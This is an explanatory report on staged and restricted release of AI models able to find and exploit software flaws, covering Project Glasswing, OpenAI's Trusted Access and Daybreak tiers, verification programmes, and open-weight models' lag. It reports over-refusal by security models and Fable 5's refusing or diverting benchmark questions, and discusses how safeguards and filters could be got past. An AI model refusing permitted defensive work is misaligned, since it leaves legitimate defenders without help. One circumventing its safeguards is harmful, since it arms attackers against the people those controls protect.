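Some findings were important. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, that would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity. A fake bank site could then have looked genuine to a customer's device. The maintainers have patched the flaw, though by November Anthropic knew of patches for only 629 of the flaws it had reported.

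### The Spectre and Meltdown embargo

Technology companies warned chosen groups about flaws long before AI models could find them. The closest precedent for Glasswing is the 2017–2018 embargo on Meltdown and Spectre, two related sets of flaws in computer processors. In an embargo, everyone who knows about a flaw agrees to keep it secret until a set date so that suppliers can prepare fixes.

Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions a program will need next and starting on them early. When a processor guesses wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in its fast memory. Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, showed that a malicious program could use those traces to read passwords, encryption keys and other data it should not be able to see. Linton and Parseghian (2018), in *Today's CPU vulnerability*, wrote that an attacker using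 one virtual machine could read the memory of another on the same server. Many processors from Intel, AMD and ARM were vulnerable.

The affected suppliers learned of the Meltdown and Spectre flaws in June 2017. Project Zero usually gives suppliers 90 days, but it extended the deadline because the fixes were complex, and the parties agreed to disclose the flaws on 9 January 2018, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*. Besides the three chipmakers, Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon knew of the flaws before publication. *The effect of Meltdown and Spectre in our communities* (Edge, 2018) reports from a panel discussion that Kees Cook, who works on Linux security at Google, tried to bring in the main Linux developers by late October. Intel also reportedly alerted some customers, including Chinese companies, before it told the US government,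 according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018).

Intel did not tell American cybersecurity officials about the flaws until they had leaked because, it said, no hackers had exploited them, Global News reported. At a hearing covered by MeriTalk, a senator said IBM was the only company that reported contacting the government beforehand. Nobody told CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated responses to such flaws for 30 years. Small cloud companies that bought the same Intel chips as Amazon also got no warning. Theo de Raadt, who leads OpenBSD, complained of "selective disclosure" that helped only the largest companies, according to Slashdot's *OpenBSD's De Raadt Pans 'Incredibly Bad' Disclosure of Intel CPU Bug*.

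The secret came out through the fixes because Linux developers work in public. They were adding a change that made computers slower, and Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and normally resists such changes, accepted it. Willison (2018) quotes an observer who thought the change looked like "a security patch being readied under pressure from a deadline". As press reports and speculation grew, Google decided that waiting had become riskier than publishing and released the details on 3 January, six days early.

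The excluded developers lost months of preparation. The developers of FreeBSD, another free operating system, learned of the flaws only in late December. On 8 January its security officer wrote that fixes were still in development and blamed the delay on the late notice (Tetlow 2018, in *Response to Meltdown and Spectre*). The developers of DragonFly BSD heard nothing, yet they had fixes within about 48 hours. Sherrill (2018), in *Intel vulnerability discussion*, concluded that without the embargo they could have protected their users almost six months sooner. Divio, a small cloud company, had to put its customers' websites into read-only mode, and three weeks later it still had not restored everything.

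Secrecy also hurt the companies inside the embargo. Developers could not discuss the Spectre fixes openly, because even the words "speculative execution" would have revealed the flaw. Some of their patches did not work, and Microsoft's first Meltdown update for Windows 7 let any user take complete control of the computer.

Even so, Art Manion of CERT/CC, which the companies had left out, told the Senate that the process had been "reasonably successful". *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (Manion, 2018) credits it with protecting many users at once through the big software and service providers, but says the companies put too much weight on preventing leaks. CERT/CC usually tells a wider group, and Manion recalled only a few leaks by those it had told, over tens of thousands of cases. Cook made a similar defence at the panel. He said the companies had chosen badly whom to tell, but that if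 the secret had come out in July 2017, nobody would have had a fix for months. Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer on the same panel, thought that foreign intelligence services had probably learned of the flaws by spying on the people discussing them, though he offered no direct evidence. If he was right, the embargo kept the secret from other defenders but not from the most capable attackers.

Glasswing avoids part of this problem because its members share a tool, which each mostly uses on its own code. The 2017 group shared one secret that affected almost everyone, so a single leak exposed almost everyone. Anthropic also reports the flaws it finds in open-source programs to their maintainers, whether or not they are members. De Raadt's OpenBSD, which was not in the group informed in 2018, got a report of its 27-year-old error in 2026. But maintainers outside the coalition still have to wait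 for reports. In May Anthropic had 827 confirmed severe flaws that it had not yet reported, so for a time it and its contractors knew about weaknesses that the programs' maintainers did not.

### Advantage for members, delay for others

At the 2018 panel, Jonathan Corbet, the editor of the Linux news site LWN, worried that an exclusive circle of large cloud companies would have an unfair advantage over smaller competitors. The same worry applies even more strongly to Glasswing, because CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco sell security. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how competitive advantage now comes from access to models as well as from talent, data and infrastructure. A small security company with excellent staff may still lose a contract to a rival that can offer Mythos.

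The launch group included direct competitors, such as the three largest American cloud companies, so no member had the model to itself. Anthropic asked members to share information with one another as far as they were able. In May it offered qualifying outside security teams the tools that it and its partners had built, for use with its public models, and Cisco published the design of its own evaluation system. These measures shared know-how without widening access to the model. In August Anthropic began working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products, and invited others to register their interest. That brought the benefit to more customers but also gave the participating companies something new to sell. Security professionals outside the coalition could apply for the Mythos models from October, six months after the launch.

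Delayed access matters more to a hospital or a water company than the effect on competition. *Asymmetry by Design* warns that denying access by default can widen the gap between rich and poor defenders, and that water utilities, schools and healthcare facilities are often valuable targets with little money for security. They do benefit from coalition members' patches, as any hospital that updated Firefox did from Mozilla's 271 fixes. But a hospital still needs access itself, or a supplier that has it, to secure its own booking system.

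Anthropic's main answer came on 21 August, four and a half months after the launch, when *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that customers on its Enterprise plan could use Mythos 5 through Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code. The customer chooses the code and gets back a list of flaws, with severity ratings and suggested fixes, and a person must approve every patch. The customer can't give Mythos 5 other instructions, such as asking it to write an attack. Anthropic reasons that people can do less harm with a patch or an alert than with direct use of the model. A patch still shows where the flaw was, so the arrangement relies on customers scanning only code they own.

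Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for groups that secure open-source software. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a starting price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost once the credits ran out. These steps help defenders who have a business account or belong to an organised open-source project. A small clinic with no security staff will probably benefit only when its software suppliers use the model on its behalf.

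### Doubts about the claims for Mythos Preview

The arrangement rests on the claim that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release, which outsiders could do little to check in April. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety engineering at OpenAI, pointed out that Anthropic had given no comparison with existing security tools and no rate of false alarms. She argued that withholding the model suited the company's image as the safety-first developer and stopped experts from testing its claims. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier likened the announcement to a "highlight reel". Anthropic had reported that security contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings in 89% of 198 cases, but not how often the model flagged sound code.

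Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, went further and dismissed the alarm as "BS from self-delusion", according to Telecom Live's *Meta's most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*. He was replying to a post from Aisle, a security company that had reproduced many of Anthropic's examples with smaller models. If public models can find most of the same flaws, keeping Mythos Preview from attackers gives defenders very little extra time. But recognising a flaw that has already been described is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code, so Aisle's results don't prove that the smaller models would have found the flaws unaided.

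Anthropic has since supplied part of what Khlaaf asked for. In May it published the share of checked findings that were real, and the rate held up as the number of checks more than tripled. The severity ratings were less reliable. Reviewers confirmed 62.4% of the flaws rated severe in May, so the 89% agreement reported in April looks optimistic, although the two figures measure slightly different things. By November outside firms had confirmed thousands of flaws, so it is no longer plausible that most of the models' findings were false.

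Evidence on how Mythos Preview compares with other tools is still limited. Anthropic described a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. But that is a single case, and Mozilla's comparison was with an older Claude model. The dashboard pools the findings of several Claude models and includes no other company's. Anthropic also reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both simulated multistep attacks in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, but these tests involve attacking networks and can't show how many more flaws the model finds in ordinary code.

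The dashboard also has a ledger that outsiders can use to check some of Anthropic's later claims. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters calculated from the details. Nobody can work out the details from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the result matches the hash. The hash can't show that the flaw was serious, or even real.

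VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, checked the ledger for gaps. In June it found that the one officially numbered flaw in Anthropic's launch research was missing, and that the dashboard showed 27 fixed flaws although Anthropic had mentioned 88 security advisories. The missing flaw, in FreeBSD, was on the dashboard by November. Five months after the launch, VulnCheck calculated that only 2,736 of 26,153 claimed findings had reached the ledger, and that Anthropic had withdrawn 245 of them. By November the ledger had grown to 7,349 entries, still less than half of the claimed findings.

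In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier was still unconvinced after the May figures. He accepted that the model was finding many flaws, some of them dangerous, but denied that it was better at this than other models, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it on data it would not release. The public version launched in June did not make outside checking much easier. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test questions or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the switch rate was 100%. Researchers who wanted to measure the full hacking skill still needed Anthropic's permission, the arrangement Khlaaf had objected to in April.

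## The case for staged release

Researchers outside Project Glasswing needed Anthropic's permission to use its models' full hacking capabilities, and at first Anthropic published no process for requesting it. Supporters of staged release would publish one, then widen access until most people no longer needed permission. OpenAI tried staged release as early as 2019, with a model that looks harmless now.

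### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could continue a passage of text in a plausible style, and the company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. So at first it published only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters followed in May, August and November.

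Between steps, OpenAI considered how easily people could produce coherent text with each size, whether anyone was misusing the published versions, how soon other groups would build their own, and how much legitimate demand there was. It also gave larger versions to outside researchers early. Readers in a Cornell University study rated the credibility of the output at an average of 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the next and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to publish. Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that somebody could retrain the model to write propaganda for a chosen ideology. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the largest version's text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone.

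In November OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, though it admitted it could not see every threat. Critics had thought the delay unnecessary from the start. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, accused the company of spreading fear and making its results hard to reproduce. In August two computer science graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the largest version, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000. They argued that withholding the model gave little protection because others could do the same, and that people building detectors needed it.

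The lack of visible abuse suggests that the critics were right about GPT-2. OpenAI may still have been right to wait, because in February 2019 nobody had the evidence that the later releases produced. The bigger weakness was that OpenAI could not undo a release, since anyone who had downloaded a version could keep it. OpenAI gave everyone each larger version at the same time in 2019, whereas in 2026 it keeps its strongest models on its own servers and widens the group of users instead.

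### Too many defenders to invite

OpenAI started its access programme for security work in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) predicted that several providers would soon offer capable hacking models, some of them open-weight, to almost anyone. OpenAI could not prevent that, so it wanted defenders to have its best models first.

Access by invitation reaches defenders slowly. Glasswing added about 150 members in its first eight weeks. At that rate, admitting 100,000 would take about a century, and Anthropic expected more defenders than that to need such tools. Many are lone maintainers or small IT departments that no AI company has heard of, but they can apply if applications are open.

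OpenAI also objects to invitations on principle. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) denied that it was "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The company promised to use clear, objective criteria, such as identity checks, and to automate them over time. Axios quoted Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, as telling reporters, "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers". With published criteria, a small firm that fails can fix what it lacks and apply again.

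OpenAI also argues that a developer learns most about a model by deploying it carefully. Tests before release can miss what a model will eventually do, because people keep getting more from it with better surrounding software and more computing time. OpenAI concluded that it could not wait for a single danger threshold before building safeguards.

The best example in favor of staged release is a case where users showed that a model was too cautious. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for approved security researchers, to refuse fewer of their requests, but they complained that it still refused too many. OpenAI then built a test of advanced security requests. In August, its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% of them and its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95.0%. OpenAI could have run such a test before release,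 but it needed users to tell it which refusals were hindering their work.

Misuse is harder to discover through user complaints. Researchers complain when a refusal interrupts their work, but a criminal has every reason to keep quiet about a successful attack. OpenAI has to look for misuse by monitoring accounts, and it may learn of some cases only after the damage is done.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

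The programme began with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Automated filters checked for suspicious security work, and developers whose accounts the filters restricted could regain access by proving their identity. According to Willison (2026), an individual submits a photo of a government-issued ID, which a company called Persona processes. A business can request access for its whole team, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. From the start, more permissive models were available only by invitation, so the programme included a small coalition.

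In April OpenAI added access tiers for people willing to do more to prove they were defenders. The most permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, could examine compiled programs for flaws without their source code. Willison found the announcement hard to follow, which is a drawback because the scheme depends on strangers knowing how to apply.

In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explained the levels more clearly with an example. A user asks for a working demonstration of a publicly known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The flaw already has a fix, and a defender might want the demonstration to check that the fix works.

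Ordinary GPT-5.5 declines to write the attack and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks whether a website runs a vulnerable version. For a user with trusted access, the same model builds a deliberately vulnerable test server, writes an attack that works on it and explains how to prevent it. The user then asks to have the attack tested on a live website. Even with trusted access, GPT-5.5 refuses and offers to help the user check their own systems. GPT-5.5-Cyber runs the test and reports that it has broken into the server, which was a test service.

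Nothing in the second request proves that the user owns the website or has permission to attack it. GPT-5.5-Cyber's answer is safe only if OpenAI has vetted the customer well and the customer keeps to authorised targets. OpenAI therefore requires stronger verification and monitors use more closely at this level. It also limits use of its more permissive models when it keeps no record of the requests, and customers who need their requests to go unrecorded to protect confidential data may find the limits hard to accept.

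Anyone who steals an approved account gains the access that OpenAI gave its owner. From June, OpenAI required individuals using its most permissive models to turn on stronger account protection. Organisations could instead confirm that their staff used a sign-in method resistant to phishing, which captures passwords through fake login pages. From September, OpenAI required every individual account in the programme to have a hardware security key, a small device used to sign in.

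By then the programme was part of Daybreak, OpenAI's wider cyber defence effort, and had two tiers. Daybreak Blue, for most defenders, removes the filters that screen requests to the general model, but the model itself still refuses some requests. Daybreak Red, for people whose authorised work includes writing attacks, adds the specialised models.

| Date in 2026 | Newest general model | Most permissive option | First users of that option |
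|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | GPT-5.3-Codex | More permissive models, not named | Invited researchers and teams |
| 14 April | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers |
| 7 May | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Defenders of critical infrastructure, in a limited preview |
| 10 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Approved individuals and organisations in Daybreak Red |
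| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Astra for advanced security work | A small group of testers |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Cyber | A small number of approved Daybreak Red customers |

The gap between the two Daybreak tiers is very wide. On the test that GPT-5.6-Cyber passed 95.0% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of requests for ordinary users and 2.0% for Daybreak Blue users. The test used requests of the kind reserved for Daybreak Red, such as linking several flaws into one attack, so it is weak evidence of how much Blue helps with routine defence. But anyone who needs to show that a complicated attack works gains almost nothing from passing the first set of checks.

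The specialised models in the restricted tier now also offer more than a lack of refusals. In May OpenAI said that GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5 and not much more capable. It trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to be better at finding and exploiting unknown flaws, though the model did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test that included writing up the findings, probably because some of its reports were too short. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a successor in November, trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within limits that researchers set. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the new model turned 948 known Linux flaws into working attacks, against 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol with the same supporting software. Some of that gain must come from the newer general model it was built on.

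Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, attributed the limited initial release of GPT-6 Cyber to concern that it could greatly strengthen cyberattacks in the wrong hands. OpenAI has now extended the older GPT-5.6-Cyber to every organisation in Daybreak Red, while GPT-6 Cyber needs a separate approval. The company has also increased its funding for the programme, from $10 million in usage credits committed in February to the $1 billion for defenders now advertised on its *Daybreak* page.

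### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic took a different route to public release. In April it planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model before relying on them for any model as capable as Mythos Preview. On 2 June it wrote that a wider release still needed safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to let defenders work, and that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built them. One week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public.

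The company managed this by accepting less precise filters. Besides cybersecurity requests, Fable 5's filters diverted some requests about biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, along with attempts to copy the model by distillation. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and that the filters would catch some legitimate work. Anthropic expected such errors to become rarer as it kept testing after the launch. Vetted customers got Mythos 5 with some of these safeguards lifted.

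This method addresses much of the complaint about speed. An accountant or a game developer could use the new model in June, while mainly people doing dual-use work had to wait. The safeguards also seem to reduce performance only slightly for other users. On one set of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports 74.6% for the current public version, Fable 5.2, and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, and attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. For cybersecurity and protein design, it reports scores for Mythos 5.2 but not Fable 5.2, so customers can't compare the two versions in the areas where the safeguards matter most.

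Anthropic can also widen access without training another model, by relaxing the filters for approved accounts. It now uses the same filters on models outside the Mythos line. Claude Opus 5.5, which is on general sale, scored 67.6% on a cybersecurity test with its safeguards off, compared with 61.7% for the earlier, restricted Mythos 5.1. A customer who got past Opus 5.5's filters might therefore have a more capable hacking tool than vetted customers had with Mythos 5.1.

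OpenAI's separate security models offer some protection against this. Someone who defeats the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra still doesn't have access to GPT-6 Cyber. But OpenAI rates Astra itself as critical for cybersecurity, its highest level of concern, so it depends heavily on filters too.

### Output-only access

Anthropic's first example of output-only access was Claude Security, whose customers receive Mythos 5's findings but can't instruct the model. Security companies are to offer the same kind of access through tools that hospitals, utilities and banks already buy, with each product limited to one defined job. Anthropic said that it and its partners would also check that the model kept to that job.

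When a partner builds a product on the model, the developer has to vet only that partner, and the product can reach thousands of customers. A hospital that would never apply for access to a hacking model can benefit from one through its existing supplier.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sorts such offerings by how much control the customer has:

- **Managed service:** the supplier's staff use the model and review the results, and the customer receives only the finished work.
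- **Constrained product:** the customer runs a tool built on the model but can't direct the model or see its raw output.
- **Unconstrained product:** any other product for customers, such as one in which they can write their own instructions.

Anthropic opened applications for managed services in October and later for constrained products. Both must do defensive work and keep records for monitoring. Anthropic does not yet accept unconstrained products. OpenAI has a similar scheme, in which partners either build its models into products with fixed tasks and selected outputs or have their own trained staff do the work.

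Defenders lose flexibility in exchange. Suppose a scanner reports a serious flaw in a hospital's booking system, and the hospital can't install the patch until the weekend. The hospital's engineer wants to know whether an attacker could reach the flaw from the public website, and whether blocking one type of request would be enough until then. If the product can't answer that, the engineer has to ask a weaker model or a consultant. Output-only access works best for routine jobs that a supplier can foresee, and these rarely include the work needed in the first hours of a real attack.

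### Anthropic's verification programmes

Direct access to the Mythos models remained by invitation only until October, when Anthropic extended its Cyber Verification Program to them. The programme had previously offered a single level of access, which gave approved security teams reduced safeguards on Opus and Sonnet, two of Anthropic's other model lines. It now has three tiers.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | Target for a decision |
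|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking flaws | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and the tools for them | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

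An individual needs a paid account and government-issued photo identification, must describe their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number and confirms that it has certain security controls. For Red Team Access, those controls include background checks on staff, and the organisation must also show that it does this kind of work.

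Small testing firms without a well-known accreditation can qualify by a separate route. A firm must have been registered for at least a year, have public information about its services, employ at least two testers with recognised certificates, and supply a recent report, contract or client reference with the confidential parts removed. This is much closer to OpenAI's ideal of stated criteria than the Glasswing invitations were, because a firm can read the list and see what it still lacks, such as a second certified tester.

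Anthropic still has a lot of discretion. Meeting the requirements for Red Team Access doesn't guarantee approval, and the company may narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also listed broader grounds for refusal, such as an organisation's legal environment and whether its main customers are military, intelligence or police bodies. Unsuccessful applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic mentions no outside body that would hear an appeal, so although the criteria are public, the company alone decides how to weigh them. The exception is the top tier, where it reviews applicants with the US government.

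Biologists apply through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, and approval in one field has no effect in the other. A tester approved for Red Team Access still meets the ordinary safeguards when asking about biological viruses. This makes sense because skill at breaking into computers is no evidence that a person can handle dangerous biology safely. A company that makes gene therapies and also wants to test its own network by attacking it has to apply to both programs.

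### What has to happen before the next step

Both companies say that access will widen, but they give outsiders little help in predicting when.

| Planned step | Stated condition | Stated timing |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos-class models for general use (Anthropic, April) | Safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs | None |
| Broader access to advanced security capabilities (OpenAI, May) | Better identity checks, limits on approved uses, and monitoring | "Over time" |
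| Mythos-class access through the verification programme (Anthropic, August) | None | "Over the coming weeks" |
| Astra's advanced security uses for Daybreak Blue (OpenAI, September) | None | After a small group of testers |
| Products in which customers can instruct the model (Anthropic, autumn) | None | None, "not yet available" |

The August promise was the easiest to check, and Anthropic kept it 46 days later. In June Penn had said there was no clear timeline for the same step. The conditions in the first two rows are sensible but include no measure of when they are met. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much better its monitoring must become, and OpenAI has elsewhere said only that it will keep expanding the programme "as we learn".

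OpenAI is more exact about when to tighten its controls. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model counts as critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. When OpenAI thought Astra might reach that level, it delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen the safeguards, and then judged them sufficient. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of Daybreak organisations got Astra first, with paying customers due to follow within days. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

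So OpenAI has a written test for deciding that a model is dangerous, but no equally definite test for deciding that more defenders may use the model's full hacking skill. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI intends to extend GPT-6 Cyber to all Daybreak Red customers. OpenAI could promise, for instance, to do so after three months without a confirmed case of misuse by an approved customer. Some misuse would go undetected, but that problem affects OpenAI's private judgments just as much, and a public rule would at least let security teams plan.

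OpenAI came closest to describing an end point in its early guidance for Trusted Access. It hoped that very few users would eventually need to join, because it would learn to screen individual requests instead of restricting whole accounts. Almost every honest user could then get help from the general model without an identity check. OpenAI has since added tiers, specialised models and stricter account checks, so the programme has become more important.

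### A staged release with no end date

A sceptic could call this a restricted coalition under another name. The company chooses a small group to get the best model and tells everybody else that access will widen later. The launch of GPT-6 Cyber fits that description. Axios described both companies as converging on selective access, and saw the strategy as creating a new centre of power to decide which defenders get the most advanced tools.

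The objection holds for the newest models. In April, May, September and November, OpenAI gave its most permissive option to a small group first, and it has not promised to stop doing so. If it releases every new model this way, a small, selected group will always have access that others lack.

It is weaker if one tracks access to a given level of skill rather than to the newest model. In April about 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview, all by invitation. By October a lone maintainer with a paid account and a passport could apply for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and expect an answer within days. Defense Access lets users check whether a suspected flaw is real, but not write new attack tools, as Glasswing members could. A permanent coalition would not have opened in this way, and neither company had to set an end date for access to widen.

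For an excluded defender, an end date matters less than whether the wait is over before attackers get an equivalent model.

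## How long a head start lasts

By the end of August 2026, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, anyone could download a Chinese model nearly as good at attacking software. The first defenders invited to use Mythos Preview had only those months as a head start, and defenders who got access later had less.

Attackers can get an equivalent capability by four routes. A rival developer may build a comparable model that they manage to use, or somebody may publish an open-weight one. The original model may escape through theft or a leak. Where the capability is knowledge of a particular weakness, other people may also discover it for themselves. Call the dates on which these routes first serve attackers R, O, T and D, and the date on which a defender starts using the capability S. The defender's head start is then

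H = min(R, O, T, D) − S

so only the earliest of the four dates counts. A defender who starts after that date has no head start at all.

The head start ends when the first route opens, so delaying the slower ones gains nothing. If an open-weight equivalent arrives in the fifth month, defenders have five months even if theft is prevented entirely. But nobody knows the dates in advance, so every route adds some risk. Suppose each of the four routes has a 90% chance of staying closed for three months. If they are independent, the chance that all four stay closed is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. In practice the routes tend to open together, because a cheaper way of training models would help both rivals and open-weight developers. This makes the chance somewhat higher than 66%, though it can't exceed 90%.

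Attackers also gain access at different times. A criminal gang may have to wait until a model is public, while a state may be able to use a domestic company's model before its release. The release date of a Chinese open-weight model is therefore the latest likely date of access for the Chinese government.

### Rival developers

OpenAI caught up with Anthropic almost at once. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tracked models' hacking skill since 2023, reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both released in April 2026, made some of the largest jumps it had seen. On an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.5 scores 162 and Mythos Preview 165 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). In June, two weeks after Anthropic launched Mythos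 5, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI's updated GPT-5.5-Cyber outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks.

Anthropic was therefore alone at this level for a few weeks at most. The head start lasted longer only because OpenAI also put safeguards on its public model and checked who used the more permissive ones. Had OpenAI published GPT-5.5 without any, Anthropic's invitation list would have protected very little after April. (How well such restrictions work against a determined attacker is a separate matter.)

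Some rivals may not need an equally capable model, because good supporting software can make up for part of a weaker model's disadvantage. Attackers can write such software too. The security company Aisle claimed in June that its own AI system was beating Mythos in several tests.

Chinese developers took longer. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, whose general abilities were close to those of the leading American models. It was weaker at hacking, scoring 32.2% in a government evaluation in which the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The federal Center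 for AI Standards and Innovation still ranked it above every earlier open-weight model.

The next Chinese release closed most of that distance. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, and in August the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai considered the model dangerous enough to restrict it to selected security partners for two weeks before publishing its parameters.

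### Open-weight models

How long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones depends on the measure. In July, AISI estimated the lag in cybersecurity at four to seven months. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need an expert. It also tested them in a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI then matched each open-weight model to an earlier closed model with similar results and counted the months between their releases.

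The best open-weight model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had published in June. It matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on the short tasks, but got only as far as Opus 4.5, from the previous November, in the simulated network. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to stick to a long plan. In internal tests of models from 2025, open-weight models had lagged behind closed ones by six to ten months.

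*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Lee and Barry, estimates the lag using Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. The best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Counting back from mid-October to those releases gives a lag of six to seven months. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests, so a difference of two or three points doesn't mean much.

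*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found a much shorter lag for general ability. It compared models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, measuring how long ago a publicly available closed model had first reached each open-weight model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, scored 337 when Moonshot published its parameters on 4 November. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the highest-scoring open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

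| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Simulated company network | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| Cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Between GPT-5.4, March 2026, and GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 6–7 months, counted to October |
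| Newer simulated networks, with better defences | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | About 5 months |
| General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |

The estimates of six or seven months and three months differ partly because they measure the lag differently. Epoch AI's figure includes the roughly seven weeks between GLM-5.3's release and the October calculation. By AISI's method, which measures from release to release, GLM-5.3 was about five months behind. Raschka compares open-weight models only with closed models that the public can use, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. His method excludes restricted models such as Mythos Preview, so it can understate how long the developer has had a capability.

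The larger part seems to be real. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's index at release, yet it did less than half as well at hacking as the leading American models. Its successor shows the same pattern. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it was about as good at hacking as the June system, while in general ability it had caught up with a model from September. Open-weight developers have been slower to reach the frontier in hacking than in most other areas, perhaps because fewer of them train for it.

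The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on those with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes their models look closer to the frontier than they are. Secret tests are therefore a better guide for a defender who wants to know when attackers will have a working tool.

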